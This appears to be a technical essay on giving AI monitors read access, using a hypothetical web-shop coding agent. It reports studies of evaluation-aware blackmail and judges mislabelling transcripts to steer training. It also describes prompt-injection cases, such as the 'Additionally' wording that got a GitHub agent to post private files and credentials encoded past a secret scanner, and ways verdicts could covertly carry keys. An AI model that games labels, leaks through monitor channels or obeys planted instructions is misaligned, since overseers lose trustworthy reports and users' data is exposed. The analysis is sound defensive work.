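4. They repeated the procedure with irrelevant patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it, in case any interference would change the model's behaviour.

Opus 4.6 almost never blackmailed anyone, framed someone for a crime or sabotaged research, whichever pattern the researchers weakened. This was true even when the change made it write much less often about being in a test.

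The results differed in a broader set of automated audits, in which another model invents scenarios and plays the user. Weakening one of the four test-related patterns moderately increased misbehaviour. Opus 4.6 then misbehaved more often than unaltered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase came from helping users with harmful requests and following harmful instructions from the operator. Anthropic suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether it is in a test. If it also does so in real use, the test results would still be accurate.

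The near-zero blackmail rate is good news, but it doesn't show what Opus 4.6 would do if it believed the scenario was real. After the researchers weakened the pattern, the model mostly stopped writing about the test, though a second method of reading its activations suggested that it was still often aware of it.

However, Lynch and colleagues later reported that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested raised its blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. The 0% rate therefore seems to have depended partly on the model recognising the test.

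With Opus 4.8, weakening any of three test-related patterns led to more deception, more omissions of important information and more help with misuse. Weakening irrelevant patterns had a similar but mostly smaller effect, and the interference also made the model's answers worse in general. Some of the increase may therefore come from damage to the model rather than from it acting as if unobserved. In the scenarios with the largest increases, the model often identified a problem while reasoning, then ignored it or left it out of its answer. A monitor that did this could identify a fault in the coding agent's change and still return "approve".

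### Judges that knew how their labels would be used

The closest evidence about monitors comes from another experiment by Lynch and colleagues, in which models judged the behaviour of other models. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, for example because following it would have helped maintain a mass surveillance system. The judge had to label whether the model in each transcript had followed the instruction, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

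The researchers changed only what they told the judge about how its labels would be used. In one version, the company would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train future models not to behave that way, so an accurate label would discourage refusals. In another, the company would use "compliant" transcripts as the examples to avoid. In a third, the researchers left out the consequence.

| Judge | Wrong labels when accuracy would discourage refusals | Wrong labels with the consequence reversed |
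|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model than Opus 4.8, gave wrong labels in 27.8% of cases when the prompt mentioned no consequence. The judges sometimes wrote that they were choosing a label for its effect on training. Because the transcripts and the correct label stayed the same, these results are stronger evidence of cause than the split between "real" and "test" in Opus 4's runs. They also show that knowing what a verdict is for can be enough to change it, even if the judge doesn't suspect a test.

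A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but the model then often refused to give any label. When the researchers kept the looser definition and added an official option to decline, the Claude judges mostly chose that option. Some still gave wrong labels, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in up to 26.7% of cases.

Judges from other companies were affected much less. In the version where accurate labels would discourage refusals, GPT-5.5 gave wrong labels in 11.1% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. These results don't show that those models make more reliable monitors, because Lynch and colleagues chose behaviour that Claude models tend to consider morally important and didn't search as hard for topics that might sway other models.

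The web shop's monitor checks timeouts and deployments, which are unlikely to raise such strong moral objections. The risk would be greater if the monitor read that the company planned to use its flags to train the coding agent, and if it disagreed with what the agent would learn.

### Contrived scenarios and newer models

Anthropic acknowledges that its 2025 scenarios were artificial. The researchers rewrote them repeatedly to make Claude models misbehave, and they removed the harmless ways for a model to reach its goal. They also put the important facts close together, which may have prompted the model to use them all. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such misbehavior in real use. The high blackmail rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a monitor would misuse what it reads.

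The artificiality could also have made the blackmail rates too low, since Opus 4 blackmailed less often when it said it was in a test. Even so, a contrived scenario is not evidence about ordinary work. The labelling experiment is easier to apply to monitors because the task was ordinary and the model had an obvious harmless option, giving the correct label.

Newer models also do better on Anthropic's tests. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on its automated audit, meaning the model's behaviour best matched what the company intends. This improvement is hard to interpret if newer models also recognise tests more often. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection to the previous model's results. It claims only that Anthropic's evidence does not fully support its reassurance, not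 that the model is unsafe.

This objection applies less to records of real work. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5's use inside the company, it found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. It found no attempts to evade oversight. Monitoring can still miss misbehaviour, and a model may behave better because it suspects it is being watched. The records also describe a model doing tasks rather than judging other agents.

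### What a monitor needs to know

A monitor would make worse judgments without information about its surroundings. If the coding agent deletes a database, the monitor needs to have information on whether the database was a disposable copy or held customers' orders. It also needs information about what the agent was allowed to do and which rules the company wants the monitor to enforce.

These are mostly facts about the case, but most of the facts that could distort a test are about the monitor itself. The web shop's monitor can judge a deployment without knowing which cases are planted, who checks its verdicts or when the company will replace it. In the labelling experiment, judges made fewer mistakes when the prompt left out how the company would use their labels.

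The two kinds of fact can overlap. A monitor that knows the score at which a case goes to a person can use the scale more consistently, but it can also keep a case just below that score. In the database example, if the agent deleted a disposable copy because staff were running a planted test, a monitor that learns why the deletion was harmless also learns that it is in a test.

### Weak trusted monitors and capable untrusted ones

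Researchers who study how to control AI agents often distinguish trusted from untrusted monitors. A trusted monitor is usually a weaker model that its operators believe could not carry out a hidden plan, even if it had a reason to. An untrusted monitor is capable enough that its operators cannot rule this out.

The argument about test results applies mainly to capable monitors. A weak monitor may read its own instructions and the list of planted cases without working out what they imply, and then the second premise fails. In that case, its behaviour in tests is a better guide to its behaviour in use. But it will probably also miss more of what the agent under review does wrong.

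A weak model can still do harm. *From 8B to Frontier* reports that, in the blackmail scenario, a system prompt giving the small model Ministral 8B more freedom raised its blackmail rate from 18% to 68%. Qwen3-235B rarely blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's experiments but leaked documents in 76% of runs. A model does not need a sophisticated understanding of its own situation to use a damaging fact it can see. But a weak model that misbehaves is also less likely to recognise a test and behave well because of it, so testers have a better chance of finding the misbehaviour before the company relies on the model.

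The same viewer role can therefore carry different risks depending on which model uses it. If the web shop replaces its weak monitor with a more capable one, the permissions stay the same, but the new model may understand files that the old one could not. The company would then have to reconsider what the monitor should be allowed to read.

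## How information can pass from the monitor to the agent under review

A password or a list of planted tests in the monitor's context is of no use to the agent under review unless the monitor passes it on. Lacking write permission does not prevent this, because a monitor with no outputs would be useless. The web shop's monitor has at least four:

- **Verdicts.** The coding agent learns each verdict when its change goes through or comes back.
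- **Written reasons.** The agent reads these so that it can try again.
- **Arguments of tool calls.** If the monitor finds a deployment token in one log and searches the log store for other copies, its search request contains the token. A log store that records searches then holds a new copy, which the agent may be able to read.
- **Records.** The monitor's transcripts and its notes for later cases reach the agent if it can open the folder where the company keeps them.

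Information can pass through these outputs by accident, because someone manipulates the monitor, or because the monitor intends it. Researchers have measured accidents and manipulation in other kinds of agent, but there is almost no evidence about intent.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to keep a running program from transmitting information to any program except its caller. He had in mind a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. A company that uses a monitor is in a similar position, except that it wants part of the result to reach another program, the agent under review.

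Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak information into three kinds. Storage channels are places where one program writes and another reads, such as a shared file. Legitimate channels are the outputs a program is supposed to produce, such as a bill for its services. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* calls these "declared outputs". Covert channels are things not meant for communication, such as the load a program puts on a system. A monitor's saved transcripts are storage channels, its verdicts and reasons are legitimate channels, and its effect on a shared rate limit is a covert channel.

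Some covert channels require only read permission. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (2022), a reader's summary of Lampson's paper, describes a system that stops programs from writing to a file while another program has it open for reading. Anyone who tries to write can tell whether the reader has the file open, so the file works as a yes-or-no signal. The PostgreSQL lock that delayed the web shop's deployment script has the same property. A coding agent whose script has to wait can infer that something is reading the orders table, even though the signal is unintentional.

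Three years after Lampson, Dorothy Denning published a rule for deciding who may see a program's output, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Every piece of data has a class that says who may see it. If a program computes a result from inputs a and b, then

class(result) = class(a) ⊕ class(b),

where ⊕ gives the least restrictive class that is at least as strict as both. If the monitor reaches a verdict from a log that only operations staff may see and a database that only payments staff may see, then only people with both permissions may see the verdict. The rule also covers results that do not quote their inputs. A one-word verdict that would have been different if a secret had been different counts as secret.

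If the web shop followed this rule strictly, its monitor could not give the coding agent any information about cases where the monitor had read data the agent is not allowed to see. The company therefore has to make an exception and release the verdict, which security researchers call declassification. The risk depends on how much a verdict can reveal and how likely it is to include secret information.

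### Accidents

A monitor can easily make the mistake of quoting a log line that contains a password, because operators want reasons they can check and a quotation is easier to check than a paraphrase.

*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar mistakes when nobody is attacking the agent. In one example, a user asks an agent to send the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The agent reads the transaction file and also sends the credit card number and security code. The paper calls data over-exposed if the agent sends it although the user didn't ask for it and the recipient doesn't need it. The same definition applies to the web shop's coding agent, which needs to know which line of the log contains a password but doesn't need the password itself.

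One test environment, built from 6,675 real tools, used prompts that led agents through chains of tools, from one that reads data to one that sends it. Of the possible chains, 57.07% over-exposed sensitive data, and 65.42% of all the fields the agents sent were over-exposed. These figures cover combinations of tools rather than everyday tasks, so they do not show how often an ordinary request would leak something. A group of language models voted on which data was necessary, and another judge might decide differently.

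Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested what happens when an agent is allowed to read data but a policy forbids it to pass the data on. They gave five models an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked for a neutral description of a product offer, written as arguments for a tool call. The tool call had fields for the four personal details. In most sessions, a memo also claimed that the details were necessary. The pressure had six levels, the last of which was an order from a supposed compliance lead.

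The researchers combined each level of pressure with four versions of the privacy policy, so every model had 24 sessions, six for each version. A session counted as a leak if at least one of the four details appeared in the arguments.

| Model | No visible policy | "Share as little as possible" | The four details forbidden | Forbidden, and the policy overrides any memo | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
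| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 20.8% |

A strict policy stopped both DeepSeek models from leaking but made no clear difference to Sonnet 4.6. Haiku 4.5's leak rate is low partly because the researchers could extract arguments from only 14 of its 24 answers and counted the other ten as clean. When a model did leak, it revealed an average of 3.25 of the four details in the profile.

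Because of the memo, the study tests the effect of pressure as much as accidental disclosure, and Dong and colleagues do not report separate results for the sessions without a memo. They also used only one task, with invented personal details, and stopped every call before it left the machine. A model might be less likely to disclose a password than an occupation. The effect of the form is the result that applies best to monitors. If a company's report template has a required field for "evidence", it gives the monitor a similar slot to fill, and an instruction to leave out secrets may not keep them out of it.

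Reading the models' prose would not have revealed all the leaks. The two DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and the accompanying text never matched the researchers' patterns for a model that knows it is making an exception. To catch such leaks, an operator has to inspect the arguments themselves.

### Instructions planted in the agent's work

An attacker can also cause a leak deliberately by planting instructions (prompt injection) in what the agent under review writes, because the monitor has to read it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* recommends that AI code reviewers see only content that has already passed review and become part of the main code. A monitor cannot follow this advice because it has to judge changes before anyone has accepted them.

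*GitInject* (2026) names three conditions that together make injection dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The web shop's monitor meets all three if the coding agent receives its written reasons. Attackers already try to exploit this combination elsewhere. Microsoft observed injection attempts in public repositories that use AI agents from several vendors. Some attackers hid their instructions in comments that a browser does not display but a model reads.

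*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such instructions work when they appear in documentation. The researchers collected 500 README files, introductory documents that explain how to install software, and added an instruction to send a private file to an outside server. A computer-use agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 then followed the installation steps. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the private file left the machine, which happened in up to 85% of trials.

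Whether the agent obeyed the planted text depended on what the text asked for. In batches of seven trials, the agent uploaded the file in six when the instruction was in the README, and in all seven when it was one link away. When the instruction was to email the file to someone, the agent complied in only one or two. Kao and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat email as risky but not file operations. A monitor may likewise treat writing reasons for its verdict as harmless, because its operator asked for them.

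In a simulation with four other models, between 46% and 79% of attempts led the model to call a function that would have leaked data. The coding agent OpenDevin issued the command to send the file, and the command failed only because the agent's sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

People and software both had trouble finding the planted text. None of 15 participants recognised it as an attack, though the researchers had asked them to improve the documents' clarity rather than to look for threats. Neither the 12 rule-based scanners nor the six language models tested as detectors caught the attacks reliably without too many false alarms. The language models' result is more relevant to monitors, which also have to pick out harmful text from ordinary work.

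The agents in these examples had a terminal and a network connection, which a read-only monitor may lack, and some of the models were already old. The more recent model in Shavit's pilot never followed the planted instruction. But newer models can still be vulnerable, and a recent demonstration on GitHub needed neither a terminal nor an open network connection.

### Private files in a public comment

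GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a repository's owner write instructions in plain English for an AI agent, which runs whenever a chosen event occurs. The agent can read the repository but cannot write to it directly. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), it can only propose changes, and a separate stage checks whether the owner allowed those operations, how many the agent proposed, and whether the text contains secrets or other unwanted material.

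Levi, in *GitLost*, describes how researchers at the security company Noma got private text through this arrangement in 2026:

1. They set up a workflow that ran whenever someone assigned an issue, read the issue's title and text, and replied with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.
2. They opened an issue in a public repository, written as a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. Anyone on the internet could have done the same.
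3. An automated process assigned the issue, which started the agent.
4. The agent followed the request and fetched the README files of a public repository and a private one.
5. It posted the contents of both as a comment on the public issue.

The model refused the planted request when the researchers made it without any lead-in, but complied when they began it with "Additionally". That word seems to have made the request look like part of the task the model was already doing.

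No company lost data, because Noma used its own repositories. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames excessive permissions and a safeguard that the researchers could bypass through wording. GitHub's documentation supports the point about permissions, since by default the agent can read only its own repository and public ones. Reports disagree about which model the agent used. Expert Insights names GitHub Copilot, while mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces a settings file that names Claude Opus 4.6.

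The workflow closely resembles a monitor with a viewer role. It could read widely, and its only output was a comment its owner wanted it to write. In Lampson's terms, the leak went through a legitimate channel, so blocking all other channels would not have stopped it. A filter that looks for passwords and keys would probably have missed it, because ordinary text from a private README looks like text from a public one.

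Another case from 2026 involved an AI reviewer. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Aonan Guan and two colleagues attacked three tools that run on GitHub, including Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code changes for security problems. Guan put instructions in the title of a proposed change. The reviewer ran commands, collected credentials and reported them as a security finding. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, an Anthropic key and a GitHub token appeared in a comment on the proposed change, where the change's author could read them.

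This is the closest published case to a monitor passing secrets to the author of the work it reviews. However, the tool was not read-only, and it had to run commands to get the credentials. A monitor that had already read a password in a log would not need to do that. Anthropic responded by blocking one command. Guan objected that the reviewer still had far more tools than a security review requires, so a reworded attack could work.

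In the attack on GitHub's Copilot agent, encoding the credentials differently was enough to get them past a scanner that looks for secrets in outgoing text. A filter on a monitor's written reasons could fail in the same way.

Guan and Noma were outside attackers who wrote their own text. The agent under review could also write such text, or pass it on without noticing. For example, if the web shop's coding agent copies a customer's message that contains an instruction into its report, the monitor reads that instruction.

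### Intent

A monitor might also pass information to the agent under review deliberately. Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether a monitor would do this with a secret it had read.

GitHub designed its workflows assuming that an agent will "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions". The assumption is sensible for security, but it is not evidence that any agent intends to do so.

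The labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues is indirect evidence. Some judges used their labels for a purpose other than reporting what they found, but those labels contained no secrets, and the judges were not trying to inform the model they were judging. A monitor would also need a reason to help the agent under review. Being a copy of the same model might give it one, but whether monitors ever have such a reason is an open question.

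### How much a verdict can carry

A designer can limit the damage without settling that question, because information theory gives an upper bound on how much information an output can carry, whatever the monitor intends.

One bit can distinguish two possibilities. An output with N possible values can distinguish at most N, so it carries at most log₂ N bits. A series of k such outputs has Nᵏ possible sequences, so it carries at most k × log₂ N bits.

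Suppose the monitor has read a random key of 40 characters, each drawn from 64 symbols. There are 64⁴⁰ = 2²⁴⁰ such keys, so the key holds 240 bits. To pass the whole key to the agent, the monitor needs at least 240 / log₂ N outputs, rounded up, where N is the number of possible values for each output.

| Output for each case | Possible values | Most bits per case | Fewest cases to convey the key |
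|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or flag | 2 | 1 | 240 |
| Approve, flag or "could not check" | 3 | 1.58 | 152 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.32 | 73 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.66 | 37 |
| Written reason of 40 characters from the same 64 symbols | 64⁴⁰ | 240 | 1 |

The web shop's monitor could convey the whole key in a single short sentence. At 40 changes a day, it would need at least six days to do so through two-valued verdicts and nearly two days through ten-point scores.

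The bound is a maximum, and an output may carry less information in practice. Dong and colleagues tested this by giving the two DeepSeek models a customer's income, which was one of three amounts, and asking them to choose one of three product tiers. When the policy allowed the models to use the income, the tier always matched it, so the tier carried the full log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. When the policy forbade using the income, the models chose the same tier in all 60 calls, so it carried no information about income. This is some evidence that models don't leak information unnoticed through a choice between fixed values, but the test covered only two models and one kind of task.

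Fewer than 240 reviews can be enough to expose a secret. The key in the example is completely random, but people often choose predictable passwords. If a password is on a list of a million common ones, 20 two-valued verdicts are enough to identify it, because log₂ 1,000,000 is just under 20. Leaking part of a random key can also be enough. After 200 of the 240 bits have leaked, about a trillion candidates remain, which a computer could try if nothing limits the number of attempts.

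The calculation also counts only the outputs the designer listed. The time a verdict takes, the monitor's searches and its use of a shared rate limit can carry information too. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. The bound is therefore reliable when the company's software delivers the verdict at a fixed time, but less reliable when the agent can observe the monitor's activity.

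### Information that fits into one verdict

Some of the most damaging information is very short. For example, one verdict can convey whether a case is a planted test, since that takes only a single bit. An agent that learned this could make its own test results misleading, just as a monitor could.

Each verdict gives the agent information about the monitor's rules, even if the verdict is correct and nobody has manipulated the monitor. Suppose the web shop's monitor flags any change that touches more than a certain number of files, and the limit is somewhere between 1 and 100. An agent that halves the remaining range with each attempt can find the limit in seven verdicts. An agent can also find the limit without planning to, by keeping the versions that got through.

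Counting bits is therefore a good measure of harm for keys, whose value depends on having nearly all the bits, but a poor one for facts about the monitor. The company can protect those facts better by keeping them out of what the monitor reads.

### Are verdicts alone safe enough?

For long random keys, there is a strong argument that the web shop should keep its monitor's broad access and only stop sending reasons to the coding agent. A two-valued verdict can't accidentally quote a password, as a written reason can, and it would have kept both the README and the credentials out of GitHub comments. Deliberate leaking would also be easy to notice, because a monitor that used its verdicts to spell out a random key would have to ignore the merits of the changes and would flag about half of them, however many were faulty. Fine-grained scores would make such leaking harder to notice, because nobody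 can say whether a harmless change deserved a 2 or a 3.

But without explanations, the coding agent would have to guess why a change was flagged. Suppose the monitor flags a change because the new version is running on only 60 of 100 machines. The agent could finish the deployment if it knew the reason, but if it sees only "flag", it may alter code that was fine. It will probably also submit more attempts, each of which returns another verdict. At three attempts for each of 40 changes a day, the monitor gives 120 verdicts, and the minimum time needed to convey the 240-bit key falls from six days to two. Unless the company also limits the number of attempts, the extra verdicts undo some of the protection gained by removing explanations.

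The people who supervise the monitor need its reasons as well as its verdict, since a verdict alone doesn't let them quickly check whether the monitor was right. The company could send the full reasons to its staff and only the verdict to the agent, but it would then have to keep the reasons out of the agent's reach. An engineer trying to help may paste one into a support ticket or a code comment, and the coding agent reads both.

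As a compromise, the monitor can choose the reason for each flag from a fixed list. With 16 standard messages, such as "not all machines run the new version", each flag carries at most four bits and the agent still learns what to fix. Passing the key to the agent would take at least 60 flags. However, the list covers only faults that somebody expected, and a monitor with broad access is most valuable for finding unexpected ones.

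## Ways to narrow a monitor's access and what they cost

Even if a company limits what a monitor can send, everything the monitor has read stays in its context and saved transcripts. The company can also limit what the monitor reads, which reduces the risk but also removes evidence. Few published experiments measure that loss in monitors, so most of the figures in this section come from other AI agents or from filters for sensitive text.

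### Permissions for named resources

The simplest limit is to replace the general viewer role with a list of permissions, each allowing one operation on one resource. The web shop might allow its monitor only to fetch changes to the checkout repository and select from the table of product prices. The narrower Kubernetes permissions released in April 2026 make such a list possible for metrics and health checks.

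Restricting a monitor to a list of permitted files keeps it from reading many of the credentials that would widen its effective authority, such as a token in the deployment log. The list doesn't help if a permitted file contains a password. The company can also leave out files about the monitor itself, such as its prompt and the planted test cases. Code-hosting services usually grant read access to a whole repository, so the company would need to keep those files in a separate repository.

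The monitor also cannot see anything the list omits. If the coding agent changes the payment service while fixing the checkout page, a monitor limited to the checkout code may have only the agent's transcript to judge that change by.

### Metadata in place of data

A database role can go further and withhold the data altogether. PostgresAI's *Monitoring security* describes such a role for ordinary monitoring software. The role can read system statistics, the sizes of tables and other objects, and normalised query text, which leaves out the values in each query. It never reads table data. An administrator can print the SQL that creates the role and check it before running it.

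With this role, the web shop's monitor could detect that a query had slowed down or a table had doubled in size, without reading any customer's order. But it could not distinguish an agent that set every price to zero from one that set the correct prices, because their queries would have the same normalised text.

The software around the role can still let people with read-only accounts delete data. PostgresAI's system stores its measurements in a database called VictoriaMetrics and displays them in Grafana, a charting program. Grafana forwards GET requests to VictoriaMetrics using its own stored credentials. Before version 0.17, anyone with a Grafana viewer account could delete measurements this way. PostgresAI now requires separate keys for deletion and three other groups of administrative functions, although some others still accept the ordinary password.

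A monitor can also learn a lot from metadata. An optional PostgresAI feature stores query results that may include table names and up to 500 characters of query text. A monitor that could not read any rows would still learn something about its situation from a table called "fraud_review_monitor".

### Redaction before reading

When a monitor needs the text of a file or log, a filter can remove secrets before the text reaches the model. The filter has to run outside the monitor, because a model that redacts its own input has already read it. The filter also has to cover the agent's transcript, where a tool result may contain a password even if the monitor has no live access to any system.

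Redaction filters can miss secrets that do not match the formats they check for. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agents' runs, reports a test in which a planted token survived redaction in all 10 runs. The developers attributed this to the test, because their invented token matched none of the filter's 14 key formats. They also withdrew an earlier claim of perfect redaction. Their explanation is fair, but the filter could miss passwords that people make up for the same reason.

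A stricter filter removes more of what the monitor needs. *PerceptFence* (2026) tested a filter for AI assistants that read a user's shared screen. On types of screen its developers had not used to build it, the filter kept 76.3% of the harmless details. It removed the name of a Kubernetes secret in all 50 cases, although the name is not the secret itself. It also removed the address of a server in all 45 cases. If an engineer had asked for help with that server, the assistant would not have had its address. The screens were synthetic, so the rates could differ in real work.

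Rewriting text removes even more harmless information than masking it. *RedacBench* (2026) scored GPT-4.1's redactions by how much harmless information remained. Masking scored 82.0, while adversarial redaction, a stronger method that rewrites the text, scored 55.1 after one round and 44.4 after two. Adversarial redaction also introduced false information, since 3.36% of the statements in its output had no support in the original. A monitor could mistake such a statement for a false claim by the agent.

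Replacing sensitive details with placeholders preserves more information than deleting them. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) replaced names, email addresses and similar details in conversations between agents with labels such as "[NAME]". A method for tracing which agent had written which passage still worked almost as well. But that task depends little on the hidden details, and a monitor may need them, for example to check whether a configuration file contains the right password.

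The company could replace each secret with a consistent label, such as "SECRET-17". The monitor could then see that an agent had changed a password or that two services shared one, but not whether the new password was correct. The labels should be random or depend on a secret key, because a reader could test common passwords against a label computed from the password alone.

### Snapshots and replicas

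Having the monitor read a snapshot, or copy, of the data protects the live system. The monitor can run a ten-minute search without delaying a checkout page, and a query that unexpectedly writes something changes only the copy. Making the snapshot still uses some capacity, but the company can schedule that work and test it.

The monitor may miss changes that do not last. Suppose the company takes a snapshot every T minutes and the coding agent makes a change that lasts d minutes, where d is less than T. If the change starts at a random time, the chance that a snapshot captures it is d / T. A ten-minute change has a one-in-six chance of appearing in an hourly snapshot. An agent that knew the schedule could time such changes to fall between snapshots. Taking a snapshot whenever the agent reports that it has finished would prevent stale data, but would still miss anything the agent had undone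 before reporting.

A replica is a second copy of a database that receives changes continuously, often within seconds. It gives the monitor fresher data and usually rejects writes. But the replica may lag when the main database is busy, so a monitor that checks a deployment immediately after it happens could see the previous state and raise a false alarm. The company can reduce this risk by giving the monitor the time of the last change the replica received.

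Neither kind of copy removes secrets. A snapshot contains the same passwords as the original, and an old snapshot may contain passwords that staff have since deleted from the live system. The company can redact a snapshot once for all its readers, which is easier than filtering every live read, but the snapshot is another store of sensitive data to protect.

### A broker that answers fixed questions

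Many checks need only a number or a yes-or-no answer. A broker, which is an ordinary program that reads the systems on the monitor's behalf, can supply these answers for a fixed list of questions. For the question "How many machines run this version?", the monitor receives "60 of 100" but not the machines' settings.

A broker that reads systems for the monitor addresses several risks. Staff can test every request for side effects and load before the monitor uses it. The broker also keeps passwords and planted instructions in the logs from reaching the model. Because the broker is a fixed program, text in a log cannot change what it does. However, it still needs credentials for the systems it reads, so an intruder who took it over would gain broad access.

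If the monitor can check whether any log line contains a given piece of text, it can recover a key one character at a time, which undoes the protection. It starts with the text that comes before the key, tries each possible next character, and keeps the one that gets a "yes". For the 40-character key from the earlier example, with 64 possible symbols, this takes at most 64 × 40 = 2,560 queries. The broker should therefore accept only choices from a list, such as a service and a day, instead of free text.

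Shavit tested a reviewer that had similarly little evidence. When his audit flagged an agent's tool call, a reasoning model could overrule the flag. The model received the user's request, the plan, the earlier calls and the flagged call, but no tool results, so instructions planted in the results could not reach it directly. It cleared 23 of 73 harmless calls and 1 of 238 malicious ones. The malicious call it cleared was an email search that the user's task might also have required.

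About a third of the harmless tasks still had a flag afterwards. Shavit explains that without tool results, the model could not check where a value in a call had come from, and it tended to keep the flag. For example, if an agent looks up an account number and sends a payment to it, a reviewer that cannot see the lookup result cannot tell whether the number came from the right invoice.

For a monitor, the main cost of a broker is that somebody has to think of each question in advance.

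### Expiring credentials and separate quotas

If a monitor logs in with a permanent password, anyone who steals the password gets permanent access. The company can instead issue a new credential for each case, valid only for the systems in that case and only for 15 minutes. This hardly affects detection, unless the credential expires during a long check.

Expiry helps less against an intruder who stays on the monitor's machine, because the intruder can take each new credential. If each credential lasts 15 minutes and the monitor does 40 reviews a day without overlap, it holds a working credential for ten hours a day. Expiry also protects only the credentials that the company issues this way, not passwords in old logs.

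Separate accounts with their own request quotas prevent the throttling described earlier, unless the provider applies one limit to all accounts. The coding agent could still use up the monitor's daily quota by submitting many small changes, so the company should set the quota per case and limit the number of submissions.

A read quota reduces detection when a difficult case needs more reads than the quota allows. The monitor should then return "could not check", and the change should wait for a person to review it.

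### Restricted verdicts

The company can send the monitor's full reasons to its staff and give the agent only a binary verdict or a standard message. This limits leaks, as the earlier calculation of bits showed.

In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) tested a monitor with restricted input and output. One AI agent held a secret, such as a deployment token, and another pressed it to reveal the secret for up to 20 rounds. Before each of the first agent's responses, a commercial monitoring model read the conversation with the secret masked and returned only the probability that the next response would reveal it.

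With the agent based on Qwen3-32B, this monitor caught 26% of the responses that leaked. A probe, a small classifier that read the agent's internal activations, caught 82%. Both had false alarm rates of about 5%.

Masking does not explain most of the gap. Raghav also trained a simple classifier that used only the words in the latest message, again with the secret masked. Given one response that leaked and one that did not, from the same scenario and round, the classifier ranked the leaking one as riskier 96% of the time, compared with 98% for the probe and 75% for the monitoring model. Unlike the monitoring model, the classifier and the probe were trained on labelled examples of leaks. A company that hides secrets from its monitor could therefore recover some of the lost detection through such training. However, the task was to predict a leak, and most monitors review what an agent has already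 done.

Asking a monitor for reasons also affects its verdicts. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), monitors that had to provide evidence missed noticeably fewer safety and permission violations but raised many more false alarms. The requirement seemed to make them read too much into text they could easily quote. Both effects remain if a company still asks for reasons but sends them only to staff. Dropping reasons altogether could reduce false alarms but increase missed violations.

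### Records of the monitor's own reads

The company can also log every request the monitor makes and check whether the case required it. For example, staff could ask why a monitor that was reviewing a timeout setting opened the folder of planted tests. This check doesn't restrict what the monitor can read, but it takes staff time, and staff may discover an unnecessary request only after the monitor has read the data.

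The log should contain the request and the size of the result but not the result itself, because that would copy any secret the monitor read into the log. The log also needs to be stored where the coding agent cannot read it. If the company uses another AI model to review the log, that model is a second monitor and needs the same access limits.

A short permission list makes the monitor's activity easier to review. If the monitor may send only a few kinds of request, a security team can exempt those exact requests from its alerts and investigate everything else. This reduces the need to choose between false alarms and exempting the monitor entirely. Refused requests then also merit an alert. The team still cannot tell from the log what the monitor inferred from a permitted read.

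### Experiments on least privilege for AI agents

Three experiments from 2026 measured ways to limit what AI agents can do. None of the agents was a monitor.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested mandatory access control, in which rules outside the agent decide whether each action may proceed. Their system, SEAgent, works in four steps:

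1. A language model labels each tool by what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive the action is, and whether its results are private or trustworthy. People check the labels.
2. While the agent works, SEAgent records which tools it has used and where information could have flowed.
3. Before each new call, SEAgent compares this record with its rules. One rule blocks email after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data.
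4. SEAgent blocks the call, asks the user or lets it through. If no rule matches, it lets the call through.

On the AgentDojo tasks, planted instructions succeeded in 39.14% of attempts against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent. In one test of ordinary work, SEAgent raised the share of correct tool calls from 70.33% to 74.73% on tasks that needed one tool, but lowered it from 79.27% to 71.34% on tasks that needed two. In a version that spread the tasks over several turns, the share on two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50.00%.

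A company could write a similar rule for a monitor, so that once the monitor has opened a log that may contain secrets, its written reasons go only to staff. The rule would have to list the written reasons as an output. Ji and colleagues' email rule covers only the email tool, so by itself it would not stop an agent from posting the same data in a comment.

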